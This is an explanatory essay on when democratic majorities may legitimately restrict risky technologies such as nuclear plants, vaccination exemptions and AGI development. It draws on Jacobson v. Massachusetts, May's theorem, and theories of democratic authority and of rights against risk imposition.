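# Whether Democratic Majorities May Restrict Risky Technologies for Public Safety

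## What legitimacy, majority rule and public safety mean here

Democratic governments restrict technologies that could injure or kill people who never chose to use them. Majorities have stopped nuclear power plants and suspended the growing of genetically modified crops, and legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such restrictions leave some people worse off, such as a company that loses its investment or a neighbour who would have accepted the danger in exchange for cheap power. Whether and on what terms the majority may overrule these people is a question for both political philosophy and constitutional law, and the answers can differ.

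The question recurs because technologies distribute their benefits and harms differently. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that an innovation's benefits are usually concrete and immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. Buyers and sellers can settle the benefits between themselves, but no one can settle a collective harm privately, so the decision falls to a legislature, a regulator or the voters.

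### Four questions about one restriction

Legitimacy is the moral standing of a public decision to be made and enforced, even against people who disagree with it. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe the general problem as "why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do". Suppose a parliament bans a new type of reactor. Whether the ban is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is wise (does more good than the alternatives), legal (within parliament's powers and consistent with the constitution) or morally justified, given what it does to the people it stops.

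Whether a law is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is good policy. A democratically enacted ban on nuclear reactors can bind the people who voted against it even if it is a mistake that costs lives because coal plants replace the reactors. A ban decreed by a junta might be excellent policy but have no legitimacy. A statute can also be lawful but morally indefensible if its real purpose is to ruin a company whose owners belong to an unpopular minority.

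Philosophers disagree about how far legitimacy can differ from justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main positions. John Rawls thought legitimacy was a weaker requirement than justice, so an unjust institution could still be legitimate. For Philip Pettit, justice concerns the social order a state imposes and legitimacy concerns how the state imposes it, so a state can fail at one and not the other. Others define legitimacy as a minimum of justice. If legitimacy depends only on procedure, a fair vote is enough to make closing a reactor legitimate, but if the decision itself must also meet a minimum standard, voters can exceed their rights even in a fair vote.

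Social scientists also use "legitimacy" in a sense that goes back to Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate when people believe in its authority. Polls can measure that belief, but it does not establish moral standing, because most of a population may sincerely believe they have a right that they do not have.

### Who decides, and how much the decision takes away

Referendums, statutes and delegated rules all count as majority decisions here, though each is further from the voters than the one before. Voters decide a referendum themselves, while an elected legislature passes a statute. A delegated rule is made by a body, such as a board of health or a nuclear regulator, under powers a legislature gave it. Maine used both a statute and a referendum to decide on vaccine exemptions. In 2019 its legislature removed the religious exemption from the state's vaccine requirements for schools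 and health care settings, and a year later 71 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026).

Delegation is routine in public health. State health laws can be quite general, as *Making State Public Health Laws Work for SARS Outbreaks* explains, because American courts let agencies fill in the details. The usual defence of such agencies is their competence. Joseph Raz, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argued that an authority is legitimate when people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A resident who wants to stay alive but cannot understand a reactor's safety file therefore has a reason to defer to an inspector who can. But Raz's test does not depend on votes,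 so a competent regulator with no democratic mandate could be legitimate under it when a badly informed electorate is not.

Restrictions also differ in severity. The mildest are duties to disclose, under which a company may do as it likes provided it publishes its hazards or reports its accidents. Performance standards go further by requiring a result, such as a cap on emissions, but leave the method to the company. Prescriptive rules fix the method too. Licensing forbids anyone to operate until an official agrees. A moratorium is a ban that ends at a set date or when stated conditions are met, whereas an outright ban lasts until somebody decides to lift it. This order is only rough, because a licence on terms that no applicant can meet works as a ban, and so does a moratorium that the legislature renews each time it runs out.

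### Risk, uncertainty and catastrophe

A risk is a chance of harm. To impose a risk is to expose other people to that chance, so a motorist who speeds past a school imposes one even if he hits nobody. If engineers know the probability of an accident, they can calculate the expected number of deaths by multiplying that probability by the number of people the accident would kill. An activity with a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing 100 people has one expected death a year, the same as an activity that is certain to kill one person every year.

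People may find one danger worse than another even when it is expected to cause as many deaths or fewer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that the 1986 reactor fire at Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and that about 4,000 of the roughly five million people who received lower doses will probably die early of cancer. Respiratory illness from American coal-fired power killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. The article concludes that the United States could replace its coal plants with Chernobyl-type reactors, suffer up to three such disasters a year, and still save lives. Many people would refuse that exchange, and theories of public risk disagree about whether they would be mistaken.

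The arithmetic requires probabilities, which nobody reliably knows under uncertainty, and new technologies usually start out uncertain. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the resulting dilemma. Early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to control it well. By the time they have learned, industries and users with an interest in its survival have grown up around it. Regulation since the 1970s has gone better than this dilemma suggests. Regulators have coped well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as new engines whose combustion gives off known pollutants. They have also coped with nuclear power and civil aviation, where a limited number of competent organisations could build precaution into equipment, procedures and training. According to the law review article, they will probably have more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms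 of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and technologies with diffuse and poorly defined capabilities.

Residual risk is the danger that remains after operators have taken all the required safety measures. It is never quite zero, and safety measures can themselves kill people. After the reactor failures at Fukushima in 2011, the authorities evacuated the surrounding communities. Projected deaths from radiation are close to zero, partly because of the evacuation, but its disruption killed about fifty ill and elderly people.

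A catastrophic risk is a chance of death or destruction on a very large scale. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic, but the survivors might recover. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as existential even if it killed few people.

### Protecting life as a task of government

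In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that governments exist first of all to keep people alive. He imagined people with no government, each in danger from the others, and argued that all of them would rationally transfer their rights to a sovereign who could protect them. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the sovereign's authority lasts only as long as the protection does, because Hobbes held that nobody can give up the right to self-preservation. He set no test of legitimacy beyond this protection.

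In John Locke's account, people have authority over themselves before any state exists, and they transfer it by express or tacit consent. A government loses its claim to obedience if it oversteps natural law, the moral law that binds people even without a state. Hobbes gives a protective government its strongest argument, but Locke explains why that argument cannot justify everything such a government might do. The twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams kept part of each view. He held that a state must provide security to be legitimate, but must also justify how it does so.

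American law calls the states' protective power the "police power". *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement* traces the name to "police" in the sense of cleaning up, and the breadth of the power to the epidemics that ravaged the colonies. The Constitution and its Bill of Rights put strict limits on criminal prosecution and the seizure of property but left the states very broad authority over disease and other threats to public health. States used this authority to quarantine individuals and sometimes whole cities. People in detention could still ask a judge to review their case through habeas corpus, the legal protection against unlawful imprisonment.

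### *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*

The U.S. Supreme Court considered how far the police power reaches in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), which *Federalism's Fallacy at the Forefront of Public Health Law* describes as arguably the most famous public health case in American history. A Massachusetts statute told local boards of health to require and provide free vaccination whenever they thought public health or safety made it necessary. Adults who refused had to forfeit five dollars. On 27 February 1902, with smallpox increasing in Cambridge, the city's board ordered vaccination for every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated since 1 March 1897.

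Henning Jacobson, a clergyman, refused vaccination. At his trial he offered to prove that it quite often caused permanent injury and occasionally death, that nobody could tell beforehand whom it would harm, and that he had suffered badly from it as a child and had seen his son suffer too. The judge excluded all of this as immaterial. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him five dollars and ordered him held until he paid.

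The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction, with two of nine justices dissenting. Justice Harlan wrote for the majority that constitutional liberty had never meant freedom from all restraint, and that the principle of self-defence allows a community to protect itself against an epidemic. The law already allowed officials to quarantine a ship's passenger who seemed healthy, and to conscript a man and send him into battle. Harlan acknowledged that doctors disagreed about vaccination, but held that the legislature should choose between their theories and that it was sensible to let a local board judge when the danger had arrived. If Jacobson could refuse, he reasoned, anybody could, and the safety of a whole population would depend on "the notions of a single individual". Harlan treated the statute's wisdom as a separate question from its legality, writing that "whatever may be thought of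 the expediency of this statute", it did not plainly conflict with the Constitution.

Harlan set limits on the majority's power. Courts would strike down a supposed safety law that had "no real or substantial relation" to safety, or that was beyond question a plain invasion of constitutional rights. They could also intervene when officials applied a valid law arbitrarily to particular people, or went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. Harlan's example was an adult whose health would make vaccination "cruel and inhuman in the last degree". This exception did not help Jacobson, because he had never offered to show that he was unfit for vaccination when the order came. Massachusetts's lawyers conceded that a board might violate the Constitution if it arbitrarily chose one class of people for immediate vaccination and put off everybody else. These limits are loose. German courts,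 which apply a proportionality test, also ask whether a milder measure would have worked as well.

*Jacobson* is an imperfect guide to restricting technology. The Cambridge order made people submit to a medical procedure, which is more intrusive than forbidding them to build something, although the five-dollar penalty was trivial compared with the loss of an industry. The danger was also present and growing, whereas a legislature that bans a reactor is trying to prevent an accident that has not happened. And in 1905 popular belief and medical authority agreed. Harlan quoted a New York judgment that a legislature may act on what people commonly believe will protect them, even if science later proves them wrong. But because most doctors favoured vaccination, he did not have to decide whether a legislature may act on a public fear that experts do not share.

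American judges still apply *Jacobson* and argue over it. The Los Angeles school district required its employees to have COVID-19 vaccinations and dismissed some who refused. In *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. v. Carvalho* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy. The majority asked only whether officials could reasonably have concluded that the vaccine would protect health and safety, and treated scientific doubt about its efficacy as irrelevant. Judge Lee, dissenting in part, read *Jacobson* as covering only vaccines that prevent people from catching and passing on a disease, and wanted the employees to have a chance to prove that this one did not. Like the harm principle, his reading distinguishes protecting other people from protecting the patient.

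The outcome also depends heavily on which right the objector can invoke. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Supreme Court Signals Reticence to Protect Public Health* (2026), a commentary from a health-law centre at Harvard, lists safety laws that were recently challenged with success under specific constitutional rights. The challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy by licensed counsellors succeeded on free-speech grounds by eight votes to one, and the challenge to Hawaii's limits on carrying guns on private property succeeded under the right to bear arms by six to three. The commentary predicted that religious objectors to school vaccination would win next. In December 2026, however, the Supreme Court refused emergency relief to a Maine father seeking an exemption for his son, though NPR reports that two justices would have granted it. That refusal settles less than a full judgment would.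 The owner of a power plant has no comparable constitutional right to generate electricity, so courts would normally apply the deferential standard.

### A town votes on a plant

An invented case with known numbers makes the philosophical disputes easier to follow. A company wants to build a plant beside a town of 100,000 people. The plant would give each resident a benefit worth $500 a year. Even with every required safety measure, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills everyone in the town. The expected toll is 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 deaths a year, although in almost any given year nobody would die. The town holds a vote, and 60 per cent choose to forbid the plant.

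## The view that voters may decide which risks to accept

One view is that the vote settles the town's dispute. Supporters of this view argue that people who share a danger and disagree about it owe one another an equal say, so a fair vote binds the 40 per cent who would have accepted the plant, even if the other 60 per cent were wrong about it.

### People who must live with one answer

The residents cannot each choose their own level of danger, because the plant either stands beside the town or does not. An accident would kill the people who voted against it along with those who voted for it. Whether or not the plant is there, some residents will have to live with a decision they oppose.

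Voters can also disagree in good faith. Even if everyone accepts the engineers' figures, a resident who would run an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $100 a year will vote for the plant, and one who would want $2,000 will vote against it. Neither has misunderstood the risk, and better measurements would not resolve their disagreement. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe the same difficulty with the values that developers build into AI systems. Anyone who could demonstrate the right values would be justified in imposing them, but nobody can. Democrats hope to fill this "justificatory gap" by giving everyone affected a say.

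The philosopher Peter Singer, whose argument for an equal say is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, thought that anyone who insists on having their own way is in effect claiming to be dictator over a life they share with others. Since these claims cannot all succeed, equal votes are a compromise in which each person gives up as much as everyone else. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why these particular people got to decide, and why the views of those who agreed with her did not count for more. After a referendum, a good reply is that she was one of the people who decided, and that her vote had as much weight as it could have without outweighing anyone else's. After a vote in parliament, the reply is that citizens had equal votes in choosing the members, who then voted as equals. Waldron accepts that elections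 only approximate political equality, and asks that they be reasonably fair.

A resident might reject the compromise and say that engineers should decide. If the town then votes on how to decide, it has assumed the method in dispute. Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, offers a way out of this regress in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). His basic idea is "public equality", which requires a society to treat its members as equals in a way that they can all see. People judge each other's interests with a good deal of bias and ignorance. Even if the wisest engineer in town ruled with perfect impartiality, the others could not check that she had, though they can check that each of them has one vote.

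Christiano thinks equal votes are most clearly fair among people with roughly equal stakes, and people who share a danger of death come close to having them. This argument for equal votes weakens as stakes become more unequal, and it fits even the invented town imperfectly. The company's owners would lose more from a ban than other residents would, and a village downwind could have as much to fear from an accident but no vote.

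If the argument works, it also gives the losers a reason to comply. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, defends the claim that when everyone has an equal say in making a law, someone who disobeys it fails to respect the others as equals. Directors who secretly built the plant after losing the vote would be giving their own judgement more weight than the judgement of most of the town.

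Waldron thinks some questions should not be put to a vote. He concedes to another legal philosopher, Ronald Dworkin, that the people in an overcrowded lifeboat may not vote on which of them goes overboard. They may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. By the same reasoning, a town may vote on whether to have reactors, but not on whether to bury the waste under one named family's house. Voters can easily evade this limit by wording a general rule so that it fits only one house.

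### May's theorem

The equality argument has a mathematical counterpart. The mathematician Kenneth May showed that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets some elementary standards of fairness (May 1952, *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*).

Write 1 for a vote to forbid the plant, −1 for a vote to allow it and 0 for an abstention. A voting rule is a function *f* that turns a list of votes into a result, which is again 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. May's four conditions have these names in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*:

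- Universal domain: the rule gives exactly one result for every possible list of votes.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters exchange votes with one another, so it does not matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, or *f*(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −*f*(v₁, …, vₙ).
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or "forbid", and one voter moves towards "forbid" while the others stay put, the result is then "forbid".

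May proved that simple majority decision is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Hansen (2009) lays out the short proof in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the numbers are equal and the rule gives "forbid". If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires "allow". But the numbers have not changed, so the rule must also give "forbid", a contradiction. Equal numbers therefore produce a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote to forbid breaks the tie, and further votes on that side cannot undo the result. By neutrality, the same holds for votes to allow.

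Suppose the town's charter requires a two-thirds majority for any ban, and all 100,000 residents vote. If 60,000 vote to forbid the plant, they fall short and the company builds it. If 60,000 vote to allow the plant instead, the company also builds it. The rule is not neutral, because the result stays the same when every vote is switched. Hansen uses a two-thirds requirement as the example of a rule that violates only neutrality. "Forbid" wins only with more than twice as many votes as "allow", so the rule in effect counts every vote to allow double. It is still anonymous, because a vote to allow gets this extra weight no matter who casts it.

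Under a presumption of liberty, those who want to restrict an activity must justify the restriction, and those who engage in it need not justify themselves. If a constitution enforces this presumption by making bans harder to pass, the voting rule favors opponents of bans. A precautionary rule that nobody may build a technology until two-thirds approve favors those who want to restrict it. The voting rule stays neutral if voters instead apply either presumption themselves when deciding how to vote.

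None of this proves that neutrality is always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the presumption of innocence as a possible reason for giving it up. Requiring a large majority of jurors to convict favours acquittal, and most people want this because they think punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Someone who thinks wrongful bans are worse than wrongful permissions can defend a two-thirds rule in the same way. But given May's theorem, they have to argue for that ranking of errors and cannot present the rule as a fair procedure that takes no side.

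The theorem also covers only two options, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out. With three, several voting methods satisfy May's conditions, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the town ranks a ban first, a licence second and free operation last. Another third ranks the licence first, free operation second and the ban last. The remaining third ranks free operation first, the ban second and the licence last, because it expects a licence to give one company a monopoly. Two-thirds then prefer the ban to the licence, two-thirds prefer the licence to free operation, and two-thirds prefer free operation to the ban, so whoever chooses which two options go on the ballot can decide the outcome.

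### Estlund on fairness and expertise

A coin toss would also be fair, since all the residents would equally have no influence over the plant, and it would cost less than a referendum. Estlund (2008) argues from this in *Democratic Authority* that fairness cannot fully explain why votes bind people. Part of the explanation must be that voters can do better than chance.

Even if good decisions matter, Estlund argues, making the best decisions does not entitle anyone to rule. He calls the step from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He holds that a justification for political power has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A mistaken view can still qualify. In Estlund's example, a state may not coerce an atheist on the basis of Catholic doctrine, even if the pope really does know God's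 will. Other views do not qualify, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the rest.

In the town, a resident can accept the engineers' accident figures and still doubt that engineers know how much danger $500 is worth, and that doubt looks qualified. A qualified reason for rejecting their pressure calculations is harder to think of, so Estlund's requirement protects the voters' authority over values better than their authority over facts.

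In his own theory, "epistemic proceduralism", Estlund compares democracy to a jury. A jailer who privately believes a prisoner innocent should not unlock the cell after a proper trial, because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth and no better alternative is acceptable. Democratic laws bind for a similar reason, within limits, even when they are unjust. The company therefore cannot escape a ban by showing that it was a mistake. Its objection that the ban is unacceptable also fails, because the requirement of acceptability applies to the system that makes the laws and not to each law separately. If the directors protest that they never consented to the system, Estlund answers that refusing would have been wrong, and that a wrongful refusal does not release anyone from authority.

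A vote that is binding under Christiano's theory may not be binding under Estlund's. If a dishonest advertising campaign left residents no better than chance at judging the plant, they would still have had equal votes, but Estlund would no longer have a reason to think the result binding. He does not rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that large electorates are almost certain to be right under strict assumptions, and he thinks surveys of voter ignorance do not prove that voters can't make good decisions. Still, his theory gives a government reason to have a legislature or a citizens' assembly hear the evidence before anyone votes on a reactor.

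### When nobody restricts, the builders decide

Defenders of the majority's authority argue that someone decides for the residents even when the majority does not interfere. If the town holds no vote and no law forbids the plant, the company's board chooses, and its few directors expose 100,000 people to a yearly chance of death. On this argument from the default, the residents lose control over the danger whether or not a government acts, and the only open question is who should have that control. Waldron's point that legitimacy is partly comparative supports this argument, since even a legislature that represents the town badly has a better claim to decide than a board that does not represent it at all. Germany's constitutional court likewise left the choice about a new type of reactor to parliament in its 1978 Kalkar decision.

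In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal apply this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a computer system that performs any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. When they wrote, the leading developers expected to build AGI in two to five years. Lazar and Pascal argue that AGI would profoundly affect everybody, and that whether to build it is a choice currently made by "a few people at even fewer tech companies", which they call "self-evidently undemocratic". Public debate had concentrated on guardrails, meaning rules that make AI development less harmful. Lazar and Pascal think guardrails are necessary, but they also want a democratic "greenlight", a public decision on whether to build AGI at all. They cite human cloning as evidence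 that societies can choose to stop a technology.

Consulting the public would not satisfy them. A company that invites comments still picks the questions, and once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, it will set its agenda around the need for a return. They also give a reason that does not depend on accidents. If AGI were better than people at governing, people would be tempted to let it set their priorities as well as carry them out, and would give up self-government without ever deciding to. If the public waited until then to vote, its vote might no longer control much.

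"Self-evidently" is too strong, though. A legislature that passes no law on AGI can still pass one later, and its members answer to voters for what they leave unregulated. Most new products reach the market without a law written for them, and hardly anyone thinks this undemocratic. This defence holds as long as the legislature can still change its mind, so it fails if the builders finish before the legislature understands what they are building, or if the result cannot be undone.

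The argument also does not show that developers should have to wait if no vote has been held. Under a guardrails regime, developers may proceed until a majority stops them, while a greenlight regime requires majority approval first. Both can use simple majority voting and so satisfy May's conditions when the vote is held, but they differ on whether developers may proceed before the vote, which could be years away. Lazar and Pascal give good reasons for holding the vote, but to justify making developers wait for it, they also need to claim that building AGI too early would be worse, or harder to reverse, than building it late.

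### Rights that a majority may not override

If a majority may forbid a power plant, it is unclear what stops it from forbidding a church. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) imagines a mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland where a stable Protestant majority repeatedly passes laws subordinating Catholics. Catholics keep their votes and their freedom of speech but lose every time. Arneson takes such cases to favour instrumentalism, the view that people should choose whichever political system has the best results, so an equal vote has no authority of its own.

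According to *High Stakes Instrumentalism* (Halstead 2016), almost all democratic theorists would let an undemocratic body such as a court intervene if nothing else could prevent a severe injustice. Halstead thinks this concession is more significant than they realize, because he believes existing democracies commit severe injustices in most areas of policy. However, he does not try to show that undemocratic bodies would commit fewer, and without that argument the concession remains small.

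Christiano derives the limits on a majority's authority from the same principle that supports the vote. A majority has authority because giving people equal votes publicly treats them as equals. When it knowingly violates the core of someone's democratic or liberal rights, it stops treating them as an equal and loses that authority. Christiano argues that the violation cancels the authority and does not merely outweigh it. If a legislature barred one innocent citizen from voting in a single election, the law would plainly have no authority over anyone. But if every democratic decision carried some weight, the wishes of millions might outweigh that one lost vote. He would let courts strike down such laws where they can reliably tell them from acceptable ones, but he is unsure whether American courts can.

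Waldron trusts courts less, because judges also settle disagreements about rights by majority vote, sometimes five to four, and they represent nobody. He also distinguishes losing a vote from being oppressed. The people who vote against a decision are often not the people whose rights it affects, and he reserves the phrase "tyranny of the majority" for cases in which the two groups coincide and the decision really is unjust. Most of the 40 per cent who wanted the plant have lost only the vote and $500 a year. The owners lost the vote and also bear the main burden of the ban, so whether they have suffered tyranny depends on whether the ban violates their rights.

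Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, answers Waldron without assuming that judges understand rights better than legislators do. He would give both a veto over any law that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights, so that a violation has to get past two institutions. Where restricting a technology affects a fundamental right, this makes restricting it harder than leaving it alone, because a court can strike down a ban on reactors but has nothing to veto if parliament never passes one.

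Ten's *The Limits of Democratic Authority* lists the liberties that Christiano protects: conscience, private pursuits, association and expression, together with a guaranteed economic minimum. None of these covers running a dangerous plant. The closest is private pursuits, but a plant that can kill everyone in the surrounding streets is not private in any sense that would explain why the neighbours should not interfere. Banning the plant still leaves its owners free to campaign for repeal, stand for office and go into another trade.

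Some restrictions on technology would exceed the limits Christiano sets on majorities. A law against publishing reactor designs would restrict expression, so it would need a much stronger justification than a law against building a reactor. A ban that left the plant's workers destitute would breach the economic minimum, though the government could keep the ban and provide income support. Libertarians would also protect property, since they regard taking it without consent as unjust whatever the procedure. On that view, the owners might have a complaint if the ban made their land or equipment worthless, but they would need a further argument to show that owning a reactor gives them a right to endanger the town with it.

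The rights objection is a bigger problem for a majority that votes yes. Suppose 60 per cent had wanted the plant. Of the ten expected deaths a year, four would be among residents who had voted against it. They could die for a benefit they had turned down, which is a much worse loss than a company suffers when voters reject its project. Most people, whatever their views on property, agree that a majority may not kill a dissenter to gain $500 each. Giving everyone an equal vote does not settle whether the majority may expose her to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for the same money.

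## The view that people have a right not to be put at risk

Philosophers who answer this question in terms of rights think the dissenter has a claim against the company before anyone votes. The company does something to her by running a plant that might kill her, and it needs her consent or a very good reason. If the town forbids the plant, it enforces her claim, much as a law against assault enforces her claim not to be hit. The vote is only one way to enforce the claim. A court or regulator could also do so, and 60,000 votes for the plant would not cancel it.

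Almost everything people do puts somebody at risk, so a right strong enough to stop the plant seems to stop motorists too. Moral philosophers were slow to take up this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), they usually judged acts whose outcomes were known and left it to decision theory to add the probabilities.

### Nozick on risky acts

Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, describes natural rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as boundaries around each person, which exist whether or not a government recognises them. Hitting someone crosses her boundary, and so does taking her car. It is harder to say whether a risky act crosses a boundary, because most risky acts harm nobody. If killing someone violates her rights, exposing her to a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed may violate them too, but then so may exposing her to a risk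 of 1 in 10 billion.

Nozick considers a rule that an act violates someone's rights if the probability of harming her, multiplied by the size of the harm, reaches a certain cut-off. But he can't find a principled way to set the cut-off. The obvious candidate is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen, and in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny violates a right. American agencies value preventing one expected death at very roughly $10 million. At that rate, a penny is equivalent to a one-in-a-billion chance of death, so a cut-off at a penny would forbid driving past a pedestrian.

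Since he has no cut-off, Nozick asks what other people may do about a risky act. They may forbid it, or allow it if whoever does it compensates either the people it actually harms or everyone it exposes to the risk.

Nozick's main argument for forbidding some acts is that people fear them even when they expect to be fully compensated. Someone who hears that a stranger may take her car next month, and that she will get full compensation, does not spend the month afraid, but she does if she hears that he may break her arm, even if she would get $500 more than full compensation. She fears the injury itself, without weighing it against the payment. A rule that let attackers pay their victims would also leave everyone else afraid and uncompensated, so the public has an interest in forbidding assault. Nozick adds that an attacker who pays afterwards can pay an amount that barely makes up for the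 loss, when the victim might have held out for more.

He thinks forbidding every risk without prior consent would go too far. People would be punished for accidents, and some valuable acts have victims who can't be identified beforehand or can be consulted only at enormous cost. He would permit some such acts with compensation, as long as they do not cause the sort of fear that assault does.

The plant is more like the broken arm than the borrowed car. The company knows who lives in the town and could ask them, and many residents would fear an accident however much compensation it promised. But fear is an unstable basis for a right. Nozick concedes that a low enough probability may dispel it, and he wonders whether people who grew up amid random violence would learn to tolerate it. If so, a town that no longer feared its reactor would have a weaker complaint than a town that feared a safer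 reactor.

On Nozick's account, a vote adds nothing to the residents' rights. A group has only the rights that its members could have exercised alone, and nobody has a right that depends on 51 per cent of the others agreeing. The town may therefore stop the plant if a single resident could do so in self-defence, but not otherwise. Nozick also thinks that a factory's neighbours owe its owner nothing for stopping an unusually dangerous process, though Germany's courts later found the question of compensation harder when the government closed reactors it had licensed. He needs a further argument to show how individual rights could give rise to a state that may forbid anything at all, and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that it fails at every step.

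### A right against risk itself

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, is more optimistic than Nozick about fitting risk into a theory of rights. He defends what he calls the Risk Thesis, that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on her. On this view, the right applies however small the risk, so a motorist who gives a pedestrian a one-in-ten-million chance of death infringes her right.

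McCarthy denies that rights are absolute, so a right not to be put at risk need not forbid driving. Suppose you suddenly need a small amount of a drug to save your life, and a neighbour who has plenty of it is away on holiday. You may take it, but you then owe him compensation, which suggests that you infringed his right even though you did nothing wrong. If he needed the drug to save his own life, you would have to leave it. So infringing a right is permissible, roughly, when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right.

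He measures the burden of a risk by expected harm, so slight risks need only slight justifications. The pleasure of a drive in the country is enough to justify ordinary driving, but speeding needs a stronger reason, such as having a critically injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no benefit to others would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent. People should also ask for consent before imposing a risk unless asking would be too burdensome, as it often is when an act exposes a very large number of people to a very small risk.

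The Risk Thesis also explains why others may step in before anyone is hurt. McCarthy holds that people may use proportionate force against someone who is impermissibly imposing a risk, and that governments may punish such a person on similar grounds. Banning a plant that imposes such a risk would be a less violent way for a town to intervene.

McCarthy holds that when a risk comes to nothing, the person exposed to it still had worse prospects. John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that she loses some of her autonomy. If someone sets a trap on one of several paths through a wood, walkers no longer have that path as a safe option, even if none of them ever takes it. Oberdiek thinks risks in general narrow people's options in this way. This would explain why residents have a complaint against the plant even in years when nothing happens. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the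 Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that on such a view the risk itself is a harm, so the familiar right not to be harmed might already cover it. He doubts that this solves the problem of everyday risks, since a passing car also makes a street less safe to cross. The ban also takes options away from the company and from the residents who wanted the plant, so a defender of autonomy still has to compare the losses.

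Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, holds that people have a provisional right not to be exposed to risk, and he proposes a test for overriding it. The exposure must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving can pass this test, because motorists endanger one another and each gains from being able to drive. An activity can fail even if its total benefits exceed its total risks, since one group might get the benefits while another bears the danger.

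Nozick discusses a similar idea from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death in exchange for the freedom to do the same. Nozick objects that a child killed by a car has borne the risk but will never get to drive. Hansson could reply that the child had already benefited from ambulances and food deliveries, but whether this makes the whole system advantageous to her depends on what counts as an advantage.

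### The paralysis problem

A right not to be put at risk threatens to rule out ordinary activity, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. In Smith's example, a man making toast has a chance on the order of one in billions of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. If she has an absolute right against every risk, he is not allowed to make toast. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, warns that an unqualified right would drastically restrict people's freedom of action. But he doesn't think an ethics of rights can treat risks to others as insignificant, so he concludes that the right needs qualifying.

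The simplest way to qualify the right is to set a threshold, so that people have a right only against high risks. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a threshold, and that it makes little sense to set one without considering the benefits of the risky activity.

Even an agreed threshold would give strange results. Smith imagines a man who picks one of 100,000 revolvers at random and fires it at a sleeping neighbour. Only one revolver is loaded, with a single bullet. If each has six chambers, the chance of killing her is 1 in 600,000. That is below a threshold of 1 in 500,000, yet anyone who saw him do it could rightly use force to stop him.

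McCarthy argues against thresholds with the example of a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If he pours it into a river, a million people each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying. If the threshold lies between these two probabilities, only dumping the chemical in the pond infringes anyone's rights, although using the river would cause one expected death, 100,000 times as many as using the pond.

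McCarthy avoids these results because he has no threshold, but he then has to explain why making toast is acceptable and very safe Russian roulette is not. He suggests that the gunman intends to impose the risk, whereas a motorist or someone making toast merely foresees it. Smith replies by imagining a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour because a third party offers him toast for doing so. He wants only the toast, but his act is hardly better than if he had wanted to endanger her. Smith then imagines a man who makes toast purely in the hope of endangering his neighbour. His motive is ugly, but she may not break his fingers to stop him. These cases are convincing, and they leave McCarthy without a good account of why making toast and the roulette differ. Smith also objects that a right is worth very little if somebody's wish for toast can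 override it.

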